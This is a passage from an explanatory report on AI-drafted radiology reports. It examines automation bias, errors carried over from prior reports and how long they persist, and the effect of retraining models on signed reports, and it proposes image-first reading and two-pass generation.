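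A radiologist's confidence is also not a reliable sign that the errors are gone. In a chest X-ray study covered in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, four of five radiologists felt more confident with AI and three read faster, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Some radiologists became less accurate at identifying lung nodules and fluid around the lung with certain products, because they reported more false positives.

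### Simulated drafts with planted errors

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested whole drafts in an early experiment, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. One qualified radiologist and two trainees reported 20 chest CTs, starting some from a template describing a normal chest, as is common practice, and the others from a draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into the same template. In half of the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as an invented finding or an omission. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

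The reports that began as drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, and those that began as templates averaged 0.38. That is about eight errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%. The change varied a good deal between readers. One reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015.

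About 15 of the 30 drafts should have contained planted errors, 15 to 45 in total. At most eight significant errors remained in the signed reports, so the readers must have removed many of the planted ones, unless GPT-4 had planted mostly trivial mistakes. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many planted errors remained, which would have been the most useful result for judging the safety of drafts. They compared drafts with and without planted errors and found no significant difference from ordinary reporting, but the groups were too small for this to be reassuring.

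The setup made errors easier to catch than they might be at work. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, so an invented nodule stood out, but an omitted nodule left only the template's normal sentence, which was not highlighted. Apart from the planted errors, the drafts drew on a radiologist's report, which made them better than many real drafts would have been in 2024. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, including one of its co-founders.

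### Drafts in clinical use

Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago put a drafting model for X-rays into routine use and published the results in 2025. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that documentation became 15.5% more efficient, with no decrease in clinical accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the radiologists were treating real patients under ordinary time pressure. But the result doesn't show how often they caught errors in the drafts, because average accuracy can stay the same even if radiologists miss many of them, as long as the drafts prevent an equal number of other errors. It also doesn't show whether radiologists saved time on typing or on looking at the images.

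Other studies have judged drafts before any radiologist edited them, so they measure how many errors the drafts contain but not how many a radiologist would correct. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), describes a large study of chest radiographs in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found false positives in 11.3% of the AI reports and 9.7% of the radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%. (The review prints the same count, 1,527, beside both the 11.3% and the 17.8%. It fits only the 17.8%, so the count beside the 11.3% is probably a copying error.) Sharma and colleagues also had reviewers rate unedited drafts from MAIRA-X.

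The largest set of results on radiologists working with drafts comes from Aidoc, which makes the investigational product First Read. Aidoc released the results on November 30, 2026, and Imaging Technology News published the announcement as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The study covers more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray examinations, some of which radiologists reported with First Read and some without. Independent subspecialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones had been written with First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's system for rating a colleague's reading.

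| Examination | Measure | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT | Disagreement of likely clinical importance | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | Reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray | Disagreement of likely clinical importance | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Important disagreements were 45% less common for CT (20 fewer per 1,000 examinations) and 31% less common for chest X-rays (15 fewer per 1,000). With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless one of the groups was very small. If First Read caused the difference, it would benefit patients substantially.

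Aidoc does not appear to have published how examinations ended up in each group, so it is unclear whether First Read caused the difference. If radiologists could choose when to use the software, they may have used it on simpler scans. If the examinations without First Read came from an earlier period or from different hospitals, other things may have differed too. Random assignment would have dealt with these problems. The announcement calls the study preliminary and uses "peer-review" to mean that colleagues checked the cases, not that a journal had accepted a paper. There appears to be no journal article and no public statement of who paid for the work, so for now it is sensible to assume that Aidoc did.

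Agreement between radiologists is also a weak test for carried-forward errors. If the prior report calls a tumor a scar, the reviewer may read that report too and accept "stable scar" for the same reason as the radiologist who signed the new report, so the error counts as agreement. Reviewers could avoid this by judging the new images before reading any earlier report, or by checking the diagnosis against biopsies and later scans.

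### Fewer errors overall, but more that match the draft

The experiments with wrong suggestions seem to contradict the studies of overall quality, including in mammography. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, had 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms with software from Lunit, which also made the product Taib and colleagues used. Mean sensitivity rose from 69.2% without AI to 84.5% with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a prospective study in which general radiologists working with AI found cancers at close to the rate of breast specialists.

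Both results can hold because the experiments with wrong suggestions test what happens when the AI is wrong, while the overall figures mostly reflect cases in which it is right. The table shows how this could work for drafts. Its numbers are all invented and describe 1,000 examinations with one important question each, such as whether a nodule is present.

| Invented example | Examinations | Wrong reports without a draft | Wrong reports with a draft |
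|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | 950 | 80 | 20 |
| Draft is wrong | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 55 |

In this example, drafts reduce the number of wrong reports by 45%, because they remind radiologists of 60 findings that they would otherwise have misjudged. On the 50 examinations with a wrong draft, however, the same radiologists get only 15 right when they see the draft, compared with 30 when they read alone. Radiologists' errors had many different causes before the drafts, but 35 of the 55 remaining errors come from examinations on which the draft was also wrong.

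Whether drafts reduce the total depends on how often they are wrong. Let e be the share of wrong drafts, s the drop in the radiologists' error rate when the draft is right, and h the rise in their error rate when it is wrong. Drafts reduce the total number of errors if

(1 − e) × s > e × h

In the example, s is 60/950, or 6.3%, and h is 15/50, or 30%, so the two sides are equal when e is about 17%. If more drafts than that were wrong, the radiologists would make fewer errors without them. If 30% were wrong, as in the Milan simulation, using drafts would produce about 46 more wrong reports per 1,000 examinations than reading alone. s and h would probably change with e, because radiologists who often find mistakes in drafts will start to check them more carefully. They may check a very good product less closely, and its rare errors may be harder to catch than those of a mediocre one.

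A hospital that counts only total errors would see them fall from 100 to 55, but not that its radiologists were missing 35 of the 50 errors in the drafts. To find that out, it has to save each draft before it is edited. Reviewers can then establish the right answer for a sample of examinations and check whether the draft and the signed report agree with it. The main figure to track is the share of wrong drafts that led to a wrong signed report. The hospital should report it alongside how often radiologists get the same examinations wrong without a draft, since some of the findings will be hard for anyone.

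A hospital also needs to repeat the measurement. The radiologist Paola Clauser, whose editorial on the mammogram study is quoted by Hall, points out that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that hospitals regularly test the AI on a separate set of cases that represent their own patients. These tests would detect a rise in e, but detecting a rise in h requires comparing drafts with signed reports.

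### When the prior report contains the same error

No study appears to have measured what radiologists do when a draft repeats an error from the prior report. In the mammogram experiments and in Acosta and colleagues' study, the researchers altered or selected only the AI's output, so their results probably overstate how easy carried-forward errors are to catch. If a draft leaves out a nodule that the prior report describes, a radiologist who reads both will notice the discrepancy and look again. When the draft takes its omission from the prior report, there is no discrepancy to prompt a second look.

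Figures for overall quality would not reveal this. Suppose ten of the 50 wrong drafts in the invented example repeat an error from the prior report. If radiologists missed these at the same 70% rate as all wrong drafts, they would miss seven. If they missed all ten because the drafts matched the prior reports, the total would rise only from 55 to 58 wrong reports, still 42% fewer than without drafts.

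Researchers could study this by extending the experiment proposed for false prior reports to four conditions: both texts correct, only the prior report wrong, only the draft wrong, and both wrong in the same way. If radiologists signed a wrong report in 35% of the readings with one wrong text and in 50% of those with two, researchers would need about 170 readings in each of those conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need somewhat more in practice, because readings by the same radiologist tend to be similar.

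The study should use natural-sounding drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text increases automation bias more than a simple category does, but found no studies that tested this directly. An experiment could show the same wrong finding to some radiologists as a mark, to others as a category, and to the rest as a sentence in a complete report.

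At the rates estimated for the acceptance test, between two and eight of every 1,000 follow-up drafts would repeat a serious error from the prior report. Collecting 170 such errors from ordinary work would therefore take between about 21,000 and 85,000 follow-up examinations, each with a reliably established diagnosis. Planting the errors would take less work, but because they have to be rare, a study would still need many sessions of otherwise ordinary cases, which is probably one reason nobody has done one.

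## Estimating how long an error survives from report to report

The repeat rates estimated for the acceptance test cover a single visit. If the radiologist signs a draft that repeats an error, the error will be in the prior report at the next scan. The model and the radiologist can both repeat it again, so one mistake can produce several wrong reports.

### A missed nodule and a false one

In an invented example, a woman has a chest CT every year after treatment for bowel cancer. On the first scan, the radiologist overlooks a 5 mm nodule in the left lung and signs a report that includes "lungs clear". A year later the nodule measures 7 mm. The drafting model receives the new images and the prior report and writes "lungs remain clear", and the radiologist signs. On the third scan the nodule measures 10 mm, and both the model and the radiologist miss it again. By the fourth it measures 16 mm.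 The draft still omits it, but the radiologist notices it and adds it to the report.

Even the corrected report can be wrong about interval change. The radiologist may call the nodule new because none of the earlier reports mentions it. A nodule that reached 16 mm within a year suggests much more aggressive disease than one that took over three years, and only the old images can show which happened.

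The other patient's radiologist mistakes the shadow of his nipple on a chest radiograph for an 8 mm lung nodule. Six months later the shadow looks the same, so the model drafts "8 mm nodule, unchanged", and the radiologist signs. The next report calls the nodule "stable", and the one after that calls it "stable over 18 months, probably benign". Nobody has checked whether the nodule is in the lung, but each report makes it look better established, because "stable" implies that someone found it again and compared it.

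A nipple shadow mistaken for a nodule could stay in the reports longer than a missed tumor would, because a tumor usually grows until someone notices it and the shadow doesn't grow. The false nodule will probably do less harm, though.

### A simple model of survival

Three probabilities determine whether an error in the prior report survives a follow-up examination:

- c is the chance that the draft repeats the error.
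- m is the chance that the radiologist signs the error when the draft repeats it.
- b is the chance that the radiologist makes the same error when the draft does not.

The chance that the error survives one visit is

s = cm + (1 − c)b

The term cm covers errors that reach the signed report through the draft. The term (1 − c)b covers those that get there without it, for example because the radiologist copied the prior report or because the abnormality is hard to see. If s stays the same, the error survives two visits with probability s² and three with s³. Adding these up over an unlimited number of visits gives the expected number of further wrong reports:

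s + s² + s³ + … = s / (1 − s)

All values in this table are illustrative.

| Example | c | m | b | s | Further wrong reports | Chance of surviving three visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 6.4% |
| Draft repeats half as many errors | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.6% |
| Radiologist signs half as many repeated errors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 1.1% |

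With the starting values, 64 of 1,000 errors would survive three visits. Halving c would reduce that to 16, because the improvement applies at every visit.

Nobody appears to have measured c, m and b together in a hospital. A value of 0.6 is higher than the roughly 39% of planted errors that models repeated in MC-CXR, and close to the 61% of cancers that mammogram readers missed when the software had missed them. Neither experiment involved a full draft based on a wrong prior report. Army radiologists missed 30% of delayed diagnoses again, but that figure includes every case with at least one later miss over any number of examinations, so it doesn't estimate s either.

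The difference between m and b measures how much a wrong draft influences the radiologist. Suppose the abnormality is so faint that radiologists miss it 40% of the time whatever the draft contains. Then m, b and s are all 0.40, whatever the value of c. The error survives as often as it does with the starting values, but a better drafting model would make no difference. A hospital needs the saved drafts as well as the signed reports to tell these two situations apart.

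Developers may be able to lower c without withholding the prior report. Patel and Liu first trained BrainDiff to identify changes from pairs of scans alone, then to write a line listing the changes before the rest of the report. Together, these steps raised the share of worsened findings that BrainDiff reported as worse from 25% to 45%.

The survival model assumes that a corrected error never returns, but in practice an old diagnosis can come back through the referral or through a drafting model that receives several earlier reports. The survival model also counts visits rather than time, although three follow-ups may take three days in intensive care and three years in a screening program. Finally, it treats s as constant, but s can fall as a tumor grows, or rise if radiologists trust earlier reports more when several of them agree.

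### Why the average misleads

Some errors are easier for radiologists and models to detect than others. If half have an s of 0.1 and half have an s of 0.7, the average s is still 0.40, but the errors last much longer than if they all had an s of 0.40.

| Illustrative outcome | All errors have s = 0.40 | Half have s = 0.1, half s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive one visit | 40% | 40% |
| Survive two visits | 16% | 25% |
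| Survive three visits | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| Expected further wrong reports | 0.67 | 1.22 |

Of 1,000 such errors, 400 survive the first visit, and 350 of those are persistent. Because radiologists have already corrected most of the others, the survival rate rises from 40% at the first visit to 62.5% at the second and 69% at the third. Someone auditing these records might conclude that errors become more convincing with repetition, although each error's chance of surviving a visit never changed.

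An audit that covers only one follow-up would find that 40% of errors survive it and predict that about 6% survive three visits, when the true figure is 17%. Hospitals should therefore follow errors over several visits and report omissions, false findings and wrong diagnoses separately.

Multiplying the average c by the average m can also give too low a figure, because a faint abnormality is hard for both the model and the radiologist. If c and m are both 0.9 for half of the errors and both 0.3 for the rest, each averages 0.6. The product of these averages is 0.36, but the average of cm is 0.45.

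### Why the draft is not a second opinion

Two doctors' agreement on a diagnosis is much stronger evidence if they reached it separately than if one had read the other's conclusion first. *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology* summarizes earlier research in which radiologists used old reports mainly for the patient's history or the previous radiologist's opinion. A model that bases its draft on the prior report may simply repeat that opinion.

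An invented example shows how much evidence is lost when a model reads the prior report. The prior report calls a spot a scar, and experience suggests a 10% chance that such a spot is a tumor. A reader who hasn't seen that report would identify a scar correctly 80% of the time, and a tumor equally often. A model that has read it repeats "scar" in 95% of cases where the spot is a scar and 60% of cases where it is a tumor.

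| Source of the second reading | Chance of a tumor if it agrees with "scar" | Chance of a tumor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reader | 2.7% | 31% |
| Model that often copies the prior report | 6.6% | 47% |
| Model that always copies the prior report | 10% | It never disagrees |

The chance of a tumor falls by almost three-quarters when the independent reader agrees, but by only about a third when the model that often copies agrees. Agreement from a model that always copies doesn't change the chance at all, so ten successive reports of a "stable scar" would be no better evidence than the first if each copied the one before.

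Because the model usually follows the prior report, a draft that contradicts that report is more informative than one that agrees with it, provided the model rarely departs from it at random. In this example, when the two disagree, the spot is almost as likely to be a tumor as a scar. Radiologists should therefore look closely at the images whenever the draft contradicts the prior report, and give little weight to agreement between them.

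A draft that the model writes from the images alone is closer to a second opinion, but it isn't fully independent of the earlier reading, because a faint tumor is hard for any reader to see.

### Models that read their own earlier reports

Only one experiment seems to have tested giving a model its own earlier reports as priors. Nicolson and colleagues compared two versions of their chest radiograph model, one given the radiologist's report on the previous study and the other given the report the model had generated for it. They also trained a version on its own reports, taking each patient's examinations in order so that the report on one became the prompt for the next.

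The scores of the two versions did not differ significantly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that using a generated prior report does not hinder the model, and that errors in that report had no significant effect on performance. Patel and Liu cite the result as evidence that generated and real prior reports work about equally well.

That is a fair reading for average report quality, but the experiment could hardly have detected carried-forward errors. Even a real prior report raised F1 for clinical findings only from 0.315 to 0.345 on the 886 test studies that had a complete one. If a correct prior report adds so little, an incorrect one may not lower the average noticeably either. The main comparison also covered all 1,624 test studies, nearly half of which had no complete earlier report from a radiologist.

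The researchers did not follow individual errors from one generated report to the next, although their test set averaged almost six studies per patient, which would have let them do so. They could have measured how often a false or missing finding in one generated report was repeated in the next, and how often it was repeated when the model received the radiologist's prior report instead. The difference between the two rates would show how much the generated prior report contributes to c.

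No radiologist edited the generated reports in this experiment. In a hospital, the prior report may be an AI draft that a radiologist edited, which would put it between the two kinds of report that Nicolson and colleagues compared.

### Copied text in medical records

Doctors were copying old text into new documents long before AI drafts. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analyzed 104 million notes on almost two million patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. Shared templates account for some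 of the duplication, but the method misses paraphrased text.

The same article warns that copied errors can spread through a record until there are too many copies to correct. This is a plausible inference, but the researchers only counted repeated words and didn't check whether the copied text was accurate.

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked copied text for errors in daily notes from a medical intensive care unit. The share of copied text in trainees' notes there rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with test results, medication records and other sources, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.

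One note included the statement "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two radiographs in the previous 24 hours. The statement may well have been correct when first written, but nobody updated it. The same can happen when a radiologist or a model copies "unchanged" into a new report. In interviews for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted that they sometimes forget to update copied text, especially when busy.

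Most of the 521 errors were omissions (61%), such as a drug the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Only 11% were outdated statements. Outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text (a correlation of 0.22) and later in the patient's stay (0.15), while the other errors showed no such pattern. Not all the errors in copied passages can therefore be attributed to copying. Grattan and colleagues relied on a single reviewer and did not measure how many days each error lasted, so their figures do not give a survival rate.

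Radiology reports may differ from daily notes, but radiologists do leave most of a draft unchanged. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) tracked the changes to 78,625 reports that trainees had drafted at a Swiss hospital. On average, 6.7 words changed in an MRI report, 6.4 in a CT report and only 0.2 in a radiograph report, so at least four in five radiograph reports did not change. "Right" and "left" were among the words changed most often, so proofreading did catch some potentially serious mistakes. The unchanged drafts may have been correct, but any error the reviewer misses reaches the final report almost word for word.

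### When signed reports become training data

An error in one patient's report can affect other patients if developers use the signed reports to train the next version of the model. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes Northwestern's drafting model, which the developers trained on the institution's own data. Its drafts appear in the software radiologists use to write their reports. If the developers later retrain the model on those reports, it will learn partly from its own text. This last step is an inference, since the paper covers only the original model.

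Training on signed reports already causes some models to invent comparisons, as *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) also found. If radiologists sign drafts that contain invented comparisons, the next training set will include comparisons that were never accurate.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme version of this loop. They trained a model to report on 9,781 real chest X-rays, then trained a fresh copy on the same images paired with the previous model's reports. They repeated this for four generations. The reports' vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94, and fewer than 1% of the last model's reports were distinct. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for images with serious disease, rose from 13.3%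 to 40.3%.

The collapse in variety is clear, but the rates for disease are less reliable because the figures contradict each other. In one place, detection of pneumothorax (air around the lung) falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of images reported as showing it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, while 95.2% of the same model's reports count as normal.

The loop was also much harsher than any a hospital would probably create, because no radiologist corrected the reports and no new human reports entered the training data. He and colleagues tried adding human reports in a separate experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Perplexity on real reports was 211.5 after four generations without human reports, 8.2 when human reports made up a quarter of the training data, and 6.2 when they made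 up three-quarters. Even a modest share of human text prevented most of the damage by this measure, although the model trained on one-quarter human reports used only 43 different words.

He and colleagues argue that human review can't be relied on to stop the decline, because the text stays fluent as it gets worse, but their own test with doctors suggests otherwise. Two physicians edited discharge summaries from successive generations until the summaries were acceptable, rewriting 57% of the text from the first generation and 88% from the last two. They clearly noticed the decline, though they might not have on a busy ward.

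*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of partial correction. In its simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care and learned each year from the latest records. Each false alarm had a probability p of becoming the recorded outcome, and p plays the same role as m. A model with a 20% false alarm rate and a p of 0.5 deteriorated less over the years than one with a 10% rate and a p of 1, although both put about the same number of errors into the records at first.

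The simulated doctors corrected errors at random, but radiologists tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the hard ones, so the same kinds of mistake would keep reaching the training data. Correction may therefore protect a drafting model less than the simulation suggests. Adam and colleagues also warn that such a model can seem stable, or even seem to improve, when developers test it against the records it has corrupted.

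Retraining can also make a model worse when its predictions were right. If a doctor acts on a correct warning and saves the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once on data its own use had influenced.

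To limit the damage, He and colleagues recommend that hospitals permanently label AI-generated text, that developers keep a minimum share of human-written data, and that a clinician approve any text meant for patients. Radiologists already sign every report, so requiring approval adds little in radiology. A simple label is too crude because a signed report can mix a model's sentences with a radiologist's corrections. If the hospital keeps each draft alongside the signed version, developers can see which sentences the radiologist changed. They still won't know whether the unchanged sentences are correct, so for important findings they should train and test the model on diagnoses confirmed by biopsies or later scans.

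## Setting the order of reading: images first, prior report and AI draft later

An error persists for fewer visits if the model repeats it less often or the radiologist catches it more often. A hospital can work on both by changing the order in which the model and the radiologist receive images and older text. The usual advice for radiologists is image-first reading, which means recording a judgment from the images before opening the prior report or the AI draft.

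### Who recommends it, and on what evidence

*Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which reading the images first might have helped. A 60-year-old man with cancer of the esophagus had a PET-CT, a scan that shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The report described a nodule in his pelvis as a suspected metastasis (a tumor spread from the original cancer). The radiologist who read the later MRI also called it a metastasis. According to Zhang and colleagues, the MRI showed typical signs of a nerve tumor, including close contact with a large bundle of nerves, but the radiologist ignored them because of the earlier report.

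Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury (2018), in *Bias in Radiology*, suggest that radiologists form an impression before they read a colleague's prior report, and consider a second opinion if the report then changes it. They also suggest that radiologists ask what they would have concluded from the prior study if they hadn't read its impression. Zhang and colleagues give much the same advice. Pesapane and colleagues are stricter and want radiologists to read old reports only after evaluating the images independently. Radiopaedia advises radiologists to make their own assessment before they look at computer-aided findings.

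All of this advice is expert opinion, supported by example cases and general research on bias. The recommendations are so similar that some authors may have taken them from others, so the four sources don't count as four separate pieces of evidence. The experiment by Aideyan and colleagues can't settle the question, because it had no group that opened the old report first. The best argument for the advice is plausible: a radiologist who hasn't yet read "lungs clear" has more reason to search the lungs. The practice is easy enough to try, but the evidence doesn't show how much, if at all, it would reduce errors.

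### Time, history and second thoughts

A radiologist who reports 100 radiographs a day and takes 15 seconds to record a first impression of each would spend 25 minutes on these notes. Some of that time isn't extra, because the note can become the first line of the report. Hiding the draft may also reduce the time it saves. A 15-second note would take about a tenth of the time that drafts saved in Acosta and colleagues' small experiment. But if part of that saving came from looking less closely at the images, image-first reading would also remove that part, which is desirable.

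Another objection to image-first reading is that radiologists read better when they know the patient's history. Busby and colleagues cite research in which clinical information raised sensitivity without lowering specificity, and a study in which earlier examinations added diagnostic value 89% of the time. They also warn against trying to avoid bias by skipping earlier studies. But image-first reading only delays the prior report. If the software opens the report automatically once the radiologist has recorded an impression, the radiologist is less likely to skip it than if opening it were optional.

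Busby and colleagues also recommend hiding the clinical history at first. For follow-up scans this probably goes too far, since a radiologist who doesn't know that a surgeon has removed part of a lung may mistake the effects for disease. A reasonable compromise is to show symptoms, operations and treatments from the start but hold back diagnoses from earlier scans. This won't always work, because a referring doctor may include an earlier finding in the request, such as "known scar in left lung".

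The most serious objection to reading the images first is that people abandon correct first judgments when they later see wrong advice. In the Milan mammogram simulation, wrong advice did almost as much harm when it came after the first judgment as when it came before. But those radiologists were choosing a category of suspicion. Image-first reading may do more to prevent omissions, where the radiologist has to search the image, although this too needs testing.

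The recorded first impression is useful even when the radiologist gives in to the later advice. The software can flag the changed conclusion and prompt the radiologist for a reason, and the hospital can later check whether such changes were mostly right. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the radiologist in the pelvic nodule case first thought of a nerve tumor. Asking a colleague about every change would be impractical, because the radiologists in Aideyan and colleagues' study revised more than one diagnosis in ten on first seeing older material. A second opinion makes most sense when the change would affect treatment.

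### Comparing with the oldest relevant study

Which older study the radiologist opens matters as much as when they open it. Zhang and colleagues show a series of CTs from a 71-year-old man with a history of colon cancer surgery and a small nodule in the lower part of his left lung. The radiologist compared the current CT only with the previous one and reported no change. Comparing all the CTs showed that the nodule was slowly growing, and later imaging confirmed that it was a metastasis.

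An invented example shows how this can happen even when each scan is read carefully. Suppose a nodule measures 4.0, 4.8, 5.7 and 6.7 mm on four successive scans, and radiologists treat differences below 1.5 mm as measurement error. Each measurement is at most 1.0 mm larger than the last, so three reports in a row describe the nodule as unchanged. But over the four scans its diameter has grown by 2.7 mm, and its volume, which depends on the cube of the diameter, is 4.7 times as large. Image-first reading would not prevent this mistake, because the radiologists didn't copy from one another.

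Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with an earlier or baseline examination as well as the previous one. The baseline should show the same area clearly and belong to the current stage of the illness. After cancer surgery, it is usually the first postoperative scan. The most recent prior scan is still necessary, because without it a nodule that was stable for four years and then doubled in three months would look like a slow-growing one. If treatment has shrunk a tumor, the radiologist also needs the scan on which it was smallest, since a tumor that is growing again may still be smaller than it was at baseline.

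Most of the report-writing models that Zhou and colleagues reviewed receive only the most recent prior study, so they can report a slowly growing nodule as unchanged for the same reason the radiologist did. Developers could add the baseline images to the input.

### Independent double reading

In independent double reading, two radiologists read the same scan, and the second doesn't see the first one's opinion, unlike a consultant checking a trainee's draft. When the readers disagree, a program can act on any suspicion, act only if both are suspicious, or ask a third reader to decide. Many programs have the readers discuss the case instead.

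The table shows how much the rule matters for a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, ten of whom have breast cancer. In this example, each reader finds 80% of the cancers, wrongly suspects cancer in 5% of the healthy women, and makes mistakes independently of the other readers.

| Invented example | Cancers found | False alarms | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 8.0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Two readers, either can recall the woman | 9.6 | 97 | 2,000 |
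| Two readers, both must agree | 6.4 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Two readers, a third decides if they disagree | 9.0 | 7 | 2,097 |

Real gains are smaller, because a cancer that one radiologist misses is often hard for the next one to see. But the pattern helps explain why studies report different benefits. Pesapane and colleagues cite a British hospital study in which double reading of screening mammograms found more cancers than single reading, and a Canadian study in which double reading of breast MRI scans led to fewer unnecessary biopsies. Depending on its rule, a program can gain more in cancers found or in unnecessary biopsies avoided.

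The main drawback is that every scan takes a second radiologist's time, which is hard to justify where radiologists are scarce. Researchers have therefore tried software as one of the readers. In the 2026 breast screening cohort that compared AI and radiologists as first readers, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first. But the sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, so the result doesn't show what a screening program would gain or lose.

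The second reader should have the old images but not the old report. Otherwise, both readers may repeat the same mistake from the report.

### Applying the same order to a model

Some drafting tools start from the prior report. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to write a new report by combining the complete prior report with the radiologist's notes on the current scan. The model must not reuse the old date, but it must copy the old description of the scanning technique exactly. If the notes don't mention an old finding, the model will probably carry it over as stable, whether or not the radiologist looked at it again.

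Two-pass generation reverses this order. In the first pass, the model receives the current images and the reason for the examination and writes its findings, which the software then locks. In the second, the model compares the current images with the old ones. A program compares the locked text with the prior report only after both passes, and lists the disagreements, such as a "scar" in the old report where the model describes a 9 mm nodule.

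Withholding the report should work better than telling the model to trust the image, which helped only partly in the GPT-5.5 pilot. The model also doesn't have to detect conflicts between image and text, because the program compares two finished texts.

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe a related method for a model that reads radiographs. They write that subtle changes, such as a fracture that only becomes visible on the second radiograph, are hard for the model to detect in a single pass. Harrison.ai's method therefore has the model read each study independently and then compares the results. In the report's example of follow-up reading, the model correctly described a patient's pneumonia as worse after two days of antibiotics, but one obvious case chosen by the developer does not test whether reading the studies separately helps. The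 model is not cleared for clinical use.

Two-pass generation has its own weaknesses. A model may call the same effusion "small" in one reading and "moderate" in another, which would look like a change. The method also can't expose errors that the model makes independently, only those it copies. If the model misses a nodule that the prior report also left out, there will be no disagreement to list.

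A developer can also supply the prior images without the prior report. Researchers have tested this option more than the others. *TemMed-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models, includes a task in which the model must describe changes using only the prior and current images. In the comparison of inputs on MIMIC-CXR, drafts agreed somewhat less with the radiologists' findings when the model had the prior image but not the prior report. In a two-pass system, the radiologist still gets the useful content of the prior report, but later.

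Keeping the draft hidden until the radiologist has recorded an impression follows Radiopaedia's advice on computer-aided findings. The Milan researchers tested this order with suggested categories, not whole drafts, so the evidence for this proposal is indirect. If one click on "normal" is enough to open the draft, radiologists in a hurry may click it without looking at the images. Asking for the main finding and its location would make that harder.

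### Marking where sentences come from

A radiologist could check a draft more efficiently if each sentence were labeled as coming from the current images, a comparison or the prior report. A model that receives everything in one prompt can't label sentences reliably, because the labels are also generated text. In a two-pass system, the software can label each sentence according to the pass that produced it.

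Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose linking statements in a report to the image, measurement or earlier study that supports them. They also suggest giving each lesion a permanent identifier, so that software can follow it even if radiologists describe it differently. Both work for the company Xylemed, and they present a design without clinical results. They acknowledge that a normal finding may have no image or measurement to link to. This makes the method less useful for catching omissions, although a label could at least show that a sentence like "lungs clear" came from the old report.

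Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of a similar idea in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*. They built ARIVE, a model that examines a chest radiograph region by region and writes down its interpretation before drafting the report. One radiologist checked 100 drafts against the radiographs and found clinically significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist rechecked them with ARIVE's region-by-region notes and found such errors in 11, including the original eight. Median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds.

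The notes may have helped, but a second look at the same drafts could also have turned up three more errors. ARIVE's drafts seem to be less reliable in statements about time. A language model compared 597 statements in the drafts with the notes and judged that 23 matched only partly. In 14 of them, the difference concerned time, which matters in a follow-up report.

Changing the report's layout is a simpler way to separate sources. According to *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), some radiologists discuss earlier studies only in the impression, so that the findings section describes only the current study. If models did the same, they would write "left-sided rib fractures are present" in the findings instead of "rib fractures are again noted", and radiologists could check that section against the new images alone.

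### A workflow for urgent chest radiographs

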